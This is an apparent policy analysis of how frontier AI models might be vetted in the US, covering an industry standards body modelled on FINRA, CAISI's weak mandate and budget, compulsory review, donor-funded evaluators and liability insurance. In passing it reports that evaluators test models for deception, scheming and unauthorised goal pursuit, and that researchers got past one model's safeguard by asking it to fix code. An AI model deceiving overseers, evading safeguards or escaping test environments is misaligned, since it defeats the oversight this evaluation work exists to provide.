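1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and thresholds. A model that reaches them counts as frontier-class, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
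2. The developer hands over the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, and looks for signs that it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
4. After release, the developer and the body deal together with any critical weakness that turns up.

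Developers would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved "effective and robust". After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger is serious enough.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply. When no rule sets a minimum, an examination can be as short as the four days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model. The body and the developers would write the tests together at first, during the period that determines whether the tests work. The body would only later write tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

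In his essay, Hassabis promises a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), where he described a board with an independent majority and members who have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He did not say who would appoint the board. If the developers appointed it, even directors with no ties to any company would owe their seats to the industry.

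The plan quickly won support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. Even David Sacks, who had dismissed outside assessments as pseudoscience, preferred it to direct government regulation. Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Support from the companies that the body would examine makes the plan easier to carry out, but it may also mean that they do not expect the examination to burden them much.

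Critics focused on the voluntary phase. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a precise plan for making testing compulsory, and wants separate audits to check whether companies meet the body's standards. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, pointed out that international standards bodies in banking and money laundering worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had been shown to work, and if the developers decided, they could prolong the voluntary phase for as long as they liked.

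### How FINRA works

Hassabis's template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American firms trading securities for customers. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA fits under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator.

FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership, because a brokerage that does not belong cannot trade. Industry fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, without an annual vote in Congress. The SEC requires that most of FINRA's directors come from outside the industry. FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval in advance, which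 often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

This structure removes one conflict of interest that IVOs face. A brokerage pays into a common fund and cannot switch to another body, so it cannot reward a lenient examiner or dismiss a strict one. A single AI standards body would have the same advantage.

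FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas Thomas expects an AI equivalent to have perhaps a dozen. If six developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay nearly $17 million, and during the voluntary phase any of them could leave and cut the budget by a sixth. No single broker has that much influence over FINRA. Thomas replies that a handful of companies is easier to watch than thousands, and thinks independent directors and whistleblower protection can offset their influence. Compulsory fees would solve the funding problem, which easier supervision does not.

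Hassabis's coordinated slowdown could also expose the companies to an antitrust case, because rivals would be agreeing among themselves to delay their products. FINRA can hold competing firms to common standards because Congress wrote its role into statute. A body that the companies or the president set up without Congress would lack that protection.

### Who would supervise the supervisors

Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that in July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped draw up a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. They could not establish how the government would fund it or what the SEC would do. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission already supervises a self-regulatory body for futures trading, so Kahn overstates when he writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority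 to delegate powers to such bodies. Neither commission has authority over the safety of AI models or much knowledge of it. If OpenAI or Anthropic sold shares to the public, the SEC would gain a say in what they told investors, but not in the safety of their models.

Thomas would have Congress create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major American developer except xAI had joined, as the self-regulator. The agency could overrule the forum's rules and penalties, and could go to court to suspend a model if the forum failed to act. The proposal answers the objection that no supervisor exists, but it would have to set up a government agency and turn a trade group into a regulator before anyone vets a model.

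Trump administration officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Under the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September, each company instead hires its own auditor, which brings back the conflict of interest that a common fund would have removed. Twelve days before the signing, Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for both independent standard-setting and independent auditing, outside White House control.

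### The charge of leniency

Critics have long accused FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has done so repeatedly, as Kahn recounts, and FINRA's own former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional fine than pay for compliance. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year.

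SLCG worked from public records, and its clients make their living from disputes over securities, so its figure of 13 may be too high. Even so, a total of zero is hard to reconcile with vigorous enforcement. The criticism of low fines applies less to AI, because a body that can withhold approval can threaten a costly delay and does not need fines. During a voluntary phase, however, the body could neither impose fines nor withhold approval.

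In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy draw a comparison with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose reputation collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits IVOs better than a single industry body, because a bond issuer could take its business to a rival agency. Nguyen and Tabassi, who advised the NSA and the government's standards institute on AI, also warn that boards can lose their independent majorities as outside directors acquire interests of their own.

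They would therefore split the work according to who pays for it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for testing equipment shared by all evaluators. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would evaluate the models. Developers would also sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This split addresses capture more directly than board seats do, but the neutral money would still have to come from taxpayers or donors.

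### Whether the Constitution allows it

American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if a public agency stays in control. Lawyers call this rule the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, the Court upheld a scheme in which producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved or changed them.

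FINRA's rules fit the pattern the Court accepted, because the SEC can reject them. FINRA's punishments are more open to challenge. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body may not put a firm out of business on its own authority.

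Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas applies the question to AI in a paper featured on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). He takes the case for delegation seriously because the government has little AI expertise, its procedures are slow, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. But he warns that audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways, and that its advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

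A standards body that could keep a model off the market would act much as FINRA tried to act against Alpine. Thomas would satisfy the doctrine by giving the supervising agency the final say on every rule and penalty. In practice, the agency would have to confirm a refusal, or at least be able to overturn it quickly, while the developer lost money every day. It would need staff who could assess the test results within days. The government would therefore still have to pay for its own experts, as it would if it licensed IVOs. A purely voluntary body raises much less of a constitutional problem because it compels nobody.

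### CAISI and its budget

The United States already has a government body that vets models, CAISI, but it is weak. Taxpayers fund it. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release, and no rule sets out what happens if it misses a problem. In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

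Published figures for the centre's budget differ because of a loan. Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the amount it could spend that year to about $15 million, as IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) explains. The president has requested $27 million for 2027.

IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The estimate is based on staff costs of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. Building tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, by far the most of any task, and running tests and following the field would cost another $13.7 million. The rest would pay for sharing results, recruiting experts, support staff, contractors and computing. On these assumptions, $27 million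 would pay for little beyond basic tests.

The estimate may be low. IFP assumes that most tests, once built, will last many years without major changes, whereas Hassabis expects to revise his tests perhaps every quarter. If he is right, the largest item in the budget will recur every year. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up with secure computing facilities, and then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

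Calls for more CAISI funding come from both sides of politics. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that CAISI lacks both a statutory basis and appropriate funding. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, the institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act both called for $100 million a year.

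Money would not solve the centre's leadership problems. Chris Fall, its second director of the year, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of its parent institute has run it on an acting basis since. The Commerce Secretary had already invited two White House officials to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

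### Proposals for a compulsory government review

Sexton wants Congress to make vetting compulsory and to bar any model that fails. He sets eight requirements for the review. It should be:

- mandatory for every developer that releases a frontier model in the United States, with the frontier defined by both training volume and ability;
- comprehensive, so that an independent evaluator answers whether this model is safe to release;
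- continuous, through development and after release;
- tiered, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first;
- flexible, with decisions that expire and that officials can reverse where possible;
- as transparent as practicable;
- light enough not to deter responsible competitors;
- open to classified information from the intelligence agencies and others.

Some of these conflict with each other. The more a decision rests on secret evidence, the less the public can learn about it. Officials can later lift a ban on an open-weight model, but they cannot recall weights that have been published. Sexton says he does not want to give the government a standing veto, since it already has one in export controls. His rule that a failed model stays off the market is also a veto, but it has a basis in law and published grounds.

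Sexton leaves open whether CAISI or licensed IVOs should do the vetting. CAISI would have clearer authority, but agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. In either case, he would give CAISI at least $100 million a year to maintain the safety standards that developers must meet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for an agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models from the day it starts work. He and Hassabis differ mainly over whether that power should come before or after reliable tests. Amodei's agency could hold up harmless models because it could block releases before its tests were reliable. Hassabis's body would have to prove its tests first, and until then it could not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The choice depends on how soon one expects a model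 whose release would be a disaster. Hassabis himself told Axios that grave biological and nuclear threats could be present in open models within 18 months, which is an argument for granting the power to block first.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a partial solution. Because the science of testing frontier models is not yet settled, they would call early verdicts provisional and certify a developer's processes and monitoring instead of one version of a model. This accurately reflects the limits of the science, but it does not answer Sexton's question about the particular model.

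An agency with full legal power can also come to rely on the companies it regulates. The FAA has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, including on Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency that could not hire enough specialists would be tempted to let developers' employees vet their own companies' models.

### The British comparison

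The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, has far more money than its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British budget as a share of all government spending.

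The British institute publishes research on frontier models, and Frazier cites its recent tests of how they may pursue long-term goals by unauthorised means. CAISI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its reports. The British experience suggests that a state laboratory can do serious technical work and tell the public about it. It does not show whether officials would use a veto well, because the institute depends on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

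### Classified knowledge and political interference

The best argument for a government vetter is its access to classified information. To judge whether a model would help a weapons programme, a tester needs to know which problems hold such programmes up, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Private verifiers can get security clearances, but less easily. The test findings can also be sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues observe that FINRA's inspections have never produced a national security asset, whereas an AI vetter's work soon would, and that the vetter's access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies.

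The events of June show the opposite danger. Amazon researchers got past one of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Anthropic, as reported by TechCentral, they did it just by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A warning about this reached officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations of the model, Sexton writes, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls that shut the model down worldwide. Access returned about two weeks later, and the administration did not explain what had changed.

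Sexton asks whether the government would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, given Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. His evidence that the two models had similar abilities is a comparison of how well they write software, which is too little to prove favouritism. But officials gave no reasons that could rebut the suspicion, and the secrecy of the review programme adds to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place.

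CAISI's move towards the White House might bring the centre influence and money, which is why some observers welcome it, the Associated Press reported. But the public has little reason to trust a vetter's favourable findings when the president's staff can hold back unfavourable ones.

Of the two problems, access to secrets is easier to solve from outside government. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group with security clearances that would pass on what intelligence agencies know about threats, without letting those agencies write the tests. The Federation of American Scientists favours federally funded research centres, which already handle classified work. Its researcher Mingyan Liu points out that the centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Protecting an ordinary government office from the officials who appoint its head and write its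 budget is much harder. The need for classified knowledge justifies a government role in designing tests and confirming refusals, but it is a weaker reason to have a department run the whole examination.

No reform of vetting would by itself remove the government's power to act outside the vetting process, which only Congress could limit. TechCentral notes that a standards body would leave export controls in place, so a determined administration could still shut down a model that had passed every test.

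### Donor-funded evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) exist because their founders saw a need and found donors, and nobody appoints them. METR measures what models can do without human help. Apollo, which began in London in 2023, tests whether models scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. AVERI works on auditing standards and campaigns for their use, but does not carry out audits itself.

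Donor-funded groups are small. In 2024 METR won about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy donors. Fortune reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026, towards a target of $13 million that would fund 14 staff for two years. FINRA spends 200 times the $6.5 million a year that this target would provide. A philanthropic budget also doesn't grow when developers release more models, whereas income from an industry levy could.

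An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to worry about losing a client over a harsh report, but it still needs the developer's goodwill to get access, as METR acknowledges in its disclosures. Developers grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to Nguyen and colleagues. They can also limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them at all, as the Associated Press observed. Embedded assessors get a closer view of the work, but they also need the developer's permission to be there.

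Donors have interests of their own. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. AVERI's first backers included Coefficient Giving and Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs. These ties don't show that any donor has distorted a finding, but they are a reason to check where a funder's money comes from. An evaluator's staff may also hope for better-paid jobs at the companies they test. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluation stops being a stepping stone to those companies.

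A donor-funded group also answers to nobody outside its own board and supporters. If METR misjudged a model, it would lose credibility and perhaps grants, but it has no licence for a government to revoke. This lack of accountability matters little while its reports are only advice, but it would matter a great deal if a law made its approval a condition of release. Few donors would want to fund such a duty indefinitely. These groups are better suited to inventing tests and examining other vetters' work, and for either task they need a legal right of access more than larger donations.

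### The arrangements compared

The table compares these arrangements with the IVO of the FRONTIER Act. "Compulsory federal review" refers to both Sexton's and Amodei's plans, which differ in detail.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the vetter | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who can refuse a release | If the vetter is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVO | The developer, from a list that the government licenses | The developer, presumably | Congress sets the goal; the IVO proposes the methods | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | It can lose its licence |
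| Industry standards body | Undecided; independent members would hold most board seats | Mostly the developers, jointly | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Nobody at first; later the body, probably subject to a public agency | Undecided; the whole industry shares the embarrassment |
| CAISI in 2026 | The Commerce Department, with growing White House influence | Taxpayers | The NSA for hacking ability; the wider framework is secret | Nobody at CAISI; the Commerce Department has used export controls | No set consequence |
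| Compulsory federal review | Congress, by naming an agency or having one license IVOs | Taxpayers, or developers if IVOs do the work | The agency, under a statute | The agency | Depends on the statute |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | The institute | Nobody at the institute | It answers to ministers and Parliament |
| Donor-funded evaluator | Nobody; the developer decides whether to let it in | Philanthropists | The evaluator | Nobody | It loses credibility, and perhaps grants and access |

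## Vetting by insurers

An insurer would have to pay for the damage if it wrongly cleared a model, unlike an IVO or a donor-funded evaluator. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays the compensation a policyholder owes to people it has harmed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects that insurers would then examine developers closely to protect their own money.

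### How an insurer would vet a developer

The arrangement would work like this:

1. The law sets a minimum amount of cover, which can vary with what the developer does.
2. Before it sells a policy, the insurer examines the developer, a process called underwriting. It can hire the specialists an IVO would have hired, or pay an outside evaluator to run the tests.
3. The insurer sets the premium from what it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. Where the evidence is thin, it charges more.
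4. The insurer writes conditions into the policy and can make further cover depend on the developer fixing a weakness.
5. Because its money stays at risk, the insurer keeps monitoring the developer for as long as the policy runs.
6. After a major change, the insurer examines the developer again and sets a new premium.

An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. An IVO also risks losing clients, but it doesn't pay claims. The surcharge for thin evidence also gives a developer a financial reason to open its records.

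Weil argues that the government would need no expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. That is easier than licensing IVOs, but harder than he suggests, because a regulator needs some idea of how likely a huge claim is to judge whether an insurer holds enough capital. As with IVOs, the regulator can learn little from a clean record when disasters are rare.

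The policy covers a developer's operations, usually for a year at a time, rather than a particular model, so nobody has to examine a model before its release unless the release triggers new underwriting. Weil's triggers are a new frontier training run, the publication of a model's weights, and abilities beyond those the insurer has already evaluated. An ordinary update would go out under the existing policy. The developer will usually be the first to know whether a model's abilities exceed those the insurer evaluated, so it could be tempted to call a major advance an ordinary update.

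Weil also doesn't say whether the developer must wait for the insurer's answer before launching a model. If the old policy stays in force in the meantime, the developer can launch first and negotiate later. If the law forbids operating without cover, and cover for a new model starts only when the insurer agrees, the insurer can in effect veto the launch. Some AI policies already on sale are closer to this second arrangement. They cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Weil prefers a policy that covers the whole developer, so that insurers need not write a new one for every update.

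Insuring the whole developer has a clear advantage because the policy also covers accidents before release. An insurer that had to pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would want to inspect the developer's test environment, which a vetter hired for the launch might never see.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers have vetted dangerous technologies before. In 1894, fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, an arrangement that looks much like the IVO one. Weil argues that it still works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it might burn, so buyers want the mark. But the people a frontier model might harm are often not the ones who buy it.

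Insurers also built the inspection systems behind boiler safety and made aviation cover depend on airworthy planes and qualified pilots. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Carmakers neither choose nor pay the institute, so it doesn't depend on them for business. This makes it a good precedent for testing that insurers fund together. It is a poor precedent for approval before release, because it generally tests cars that are already on sale, and insurers can check its ratings against a huge number of accidents.

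Nuclear power is the closest parallel, because accidents are rare and potentially enormous. Utilities could not get affordable insurance for the first commercial reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and committed the government to covering losses above a certain level. Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that score badly.

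Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the report's rate would mean one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the truth.

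The insurers, who had money at risk, had therefore judged a rare danger better than the official experts, despite having very little loss history. But a federal regulator also licenses and inspects every American reactor, so the insurers only supplemented public oversight. The pool's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation, which suggests that even successful insurers are unwilling to risk much more on a nuclear disaster.

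### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make a company careless, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout examines when the insurer's efforts outweigh it.

Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would probably gain from compulsory cover. Two research organisations, not AIUC, funded the paper. Trout has said that he finished the research before joining the company, though *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Dattani and Kvist, describes him as a consultant to it. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, also sits on METR's board, so an insurer that relied on AIUC's advice and METR's tests would not be getting two fully separate opinions.

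Trout starts from the care a company would take if it bore the full cost of any harm and weighed that cost rationally. Several things push real companies below that level. They cannot pay for a large enough disaster, they are racing competitors, they are overconfident, and their safety research helps rivals who did not pay for it. Insurance then has two opposite effects:

change in care = care the insurer brings about − care lost to moral hazard

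Drawing on a wide range of industries, Trout predicts that if a company is already careful enough, insurance can only make it less careful, and that otherwise the result depends on how hard the insurer works.

| | Insurers are more likely to reduce harm | Insurers are less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Strangers | Customers, whom the company already has reason to protect |
| Losses | Rare and very large | Small and frequent |
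| Policyholders | A few large companies | Many small ones |
| Insurer | A specialist, especially one its policyholders own | A generalist, or a subsidiary of the company it insures |
| Danger | Known, even if its odds are uncertain | Unforeseen, or slow to produce claims |
| Liability | Clear and strict | Cheaper to fight in court than to prevent |

Studies of pollution support the table's row on losses. Insurance seems to have made companies more careful about oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but sometimes less careful about small, frequent pollution. Terrorism shows how insurers treat a danger that nobody foresees. Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, they excluded it or raised their prices so steeply that O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid over 275 times as much for each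 dollar of cover.

Frontier AI fits the first three rows well, since a handful of large companies could do great harm to strangers. The last row depends on the courts. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance probably won't work if the developer isn't liable.

Which insurers vet the models depends on how legislators write the insurance requirement. Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover while letting insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would meet that requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive would be a poor vetter because it isn't independent and its losses are its parent's own. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, ban such captives,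 and accept only insurers with strong credit ratings.

Such cover would be expensive. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to be reluctant to offer much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, under the threat that the government will otherwise require insurers to offer joint cover.

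A mutual insurer would resemble the industry body that Hassabis proposed, except that its members would pay for one another's disasters. Each member would therefore want strict examination of the others, even while seeking a low premium for itself. This financial stake would guard against leniency better than the prospect of shared embarrassment. But with so few members, they might agree to be lenient with everyone.

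### The warning from cyber insurance

The leading sceptics point to cyber insurance, which grew quickly but did little for safety. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would spread good computer security by rewarding it with lower premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, find that this mostly didn't happen. Examining a company's network properly was difficult and expensive, so insurers sent out questionnaires instead. A firm could truthfully report that it used two-step logins while leaving old accounts unprotected. Insurers based most prices on revenue and industry, so better security barely affected a firm's premium.

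AI insurers that set premiums by revenue would do hardly any vetting, because they wouldn't need to examine the models. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules imposed in advance, including compulsory audits and tests, are likely to change much.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and require particular controls. He adds that even crude premiums rise with a company's activity and so discourage reckless expansion. The second point may be right, but it supports taxing AI rather than examining it. The first point is more relevant. Insurers can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. Whether they will pay for a thorough attack depends on how much of the possible loss they bear.

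### Losses beyond any insurer

Insurers currently bear very little of the risk from AI models. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Munich Re offers at most $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, Hindustan Times reports in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Such policies can still lead to some vetting, because insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to err.

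Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the same filing, the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Many insurers are choosing not to cover AI. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies, Bloomberg Law reports. These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and they don't stop a specialist from insuring a developer. But they suggest that insurers would rather avoid a risk they cannot price than study it. CSIS attributes the exclusions mainly to insurers' inability to see how clients use AI. It wants licensed IVOs to supply that information, so that verifiers and insurers would work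 together, whereas Weil would have insurers replace the verifiers.

Compulsory cover of $2 billion would be several times what OpenAI reportedly has, but small compared with the damage in the worst outcomes. Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. If that happened, the insurer would bear 1 per cent of the loss.

| | Whole loss | Insurer's share |
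|---|---|---|
| Damage if the catastrophe happens | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected cost per year | $200 million | $2 million |
| Yearly benefit of halving the chance | $100 million | $1 million |

The risk of a catastrophe adds only about $2 million to a premium that probably exceeds $100 million. A yearly examination that cost $5 million and halved that risk would be a bargain for the public, but the insurer would lose money on it unless it also prevented smaller claims. Even with $20 billion of coverage, which Trout considers the most any company can buy, the insurer would bear only a tenth of the loss.

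Weil accepts that, for such extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. This slightly understates the insurer's stake, since a $2 billion payout would hurt it far more than losing a client would hurt an auditor. But the insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so a $3 billion disaster would cost it as much as a $200 billion one.

He answers that the same precautions, such as better containment and protection against theft, often reduce both everyday claims and the chance of a catastrophe. An insurer that cares only about everyday claims therefore still helps prevent catastrophes. This is convincing for agents that escape from test environments. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, where the insurer may see no small claims before the first disaster and may have little reason to pay for an expensive test.

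### Covering the rest

Several proposals would make more money available to cover the largest losses. Weil suggests making developers liable for one another's catastrophes, as the Price-Anderson Act does with reactor operators. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* works out such a scheme, in which the other frontier developers would have to cover any damage that the developer who caused it could not pay for, in proportion to how risky each of them was. If the developer behind the $200 billion disaster could pay $50 billion, including insurance, five others with equal shares would owe $30 billion each.

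No one is better qualified to spot a developer's mistakes than a rival developer, and a possible bill of $30 billion is a strong reason to look for them. But rivals would need to see one another's unreleased models, which trade secrets and competition law make difficult. A jointly owned insurer could inspect the models for them, and Friedman notes that large American law firms have formed mutual insurers of this kind. His formula for risk is weaker because it might use computing power and AI revenue, which measure a developer's size but indicate little about how careful it is.

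The government could also cover losses above what insurers can pay. It already shares the cost of major terrorist attacks under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Congress could choose a different limit for AI. This would help victims, but would not by itself make anyone more careful. The terrorism programme doesn't adjust its charges to risk, and Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful.

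*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging each developer a fee based on its risk. Officials would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. They would reward honest answers using the Bayesian truth serum, a method that gives larger rewards for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. This can encourage experts to say what they believe, but it can't make them well informed, so somebody would still have to examine the models.

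Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes bonds for AI modeled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would pay into a fund and receive a high yearly return from the developer. If a defined disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Developers with better safety scores would pay less.

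Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of the fund a year, and would want four to six times that amount on top for taking on such an uncertain risk:

yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million, which would cover at most 0.25 per cent of a $200 billion loss. Even the $5 billion that Reti and Weil hope for within years would cover only 2.5 per cent. The bonds might be more useful for the information they provide, since the price investors demanded would reflect how dangerous they thought AI was. But investors would depend heavily on the safety scores, so a careless scorer could mislead the whole market.

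Weil's remaining remedy is to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while public officials oversee the dangers that premiums don't reflect. Outsiders could then see whether an insurer had looked for catastrophic risks at all. But an insurer could meet the disclosure requirement by truthfully reporting that it had never tested a model's knowledge of biology. To prevent that, officials would have to specify which tests are compulsory, and they would need some of the AI expertise that Weil hoped they could do without.

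## Choosing and paying the vetter so that thorough work pays

A vetter can be careless without committing fraud. An insurer may skip an expensive test because the test would save it too little money, and other vetters have similar incentives. A vetter may run the tests it already has and leave out the ones it would have to invent. When a result looks odd just before launch, it may accept the developer's explanation. It can report accurately on everything it did and still miss a serious flaw.

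Vetters also want developers to invite them back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had admitted to her that they "have to be careful" for this reason. Nonprofits that take no fees, such as METR, face the same pressure.

For now, developers choose their own vetters. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good picks. But a developer that picks demanding vetters can later switch to easier ones. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that developers' pledges to bring in outside evaluators left open who would fund the work.

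### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows when careful work is worth a vetter's while. The numbers are purely illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance that the AI model has a serious flaw | 0.1 |
| dT | Chance that thorough work finds the flaw | 0.8 |
| dP | Chance that perfunctory work finds it | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that a missed flaw later comes to light | 0.2 |
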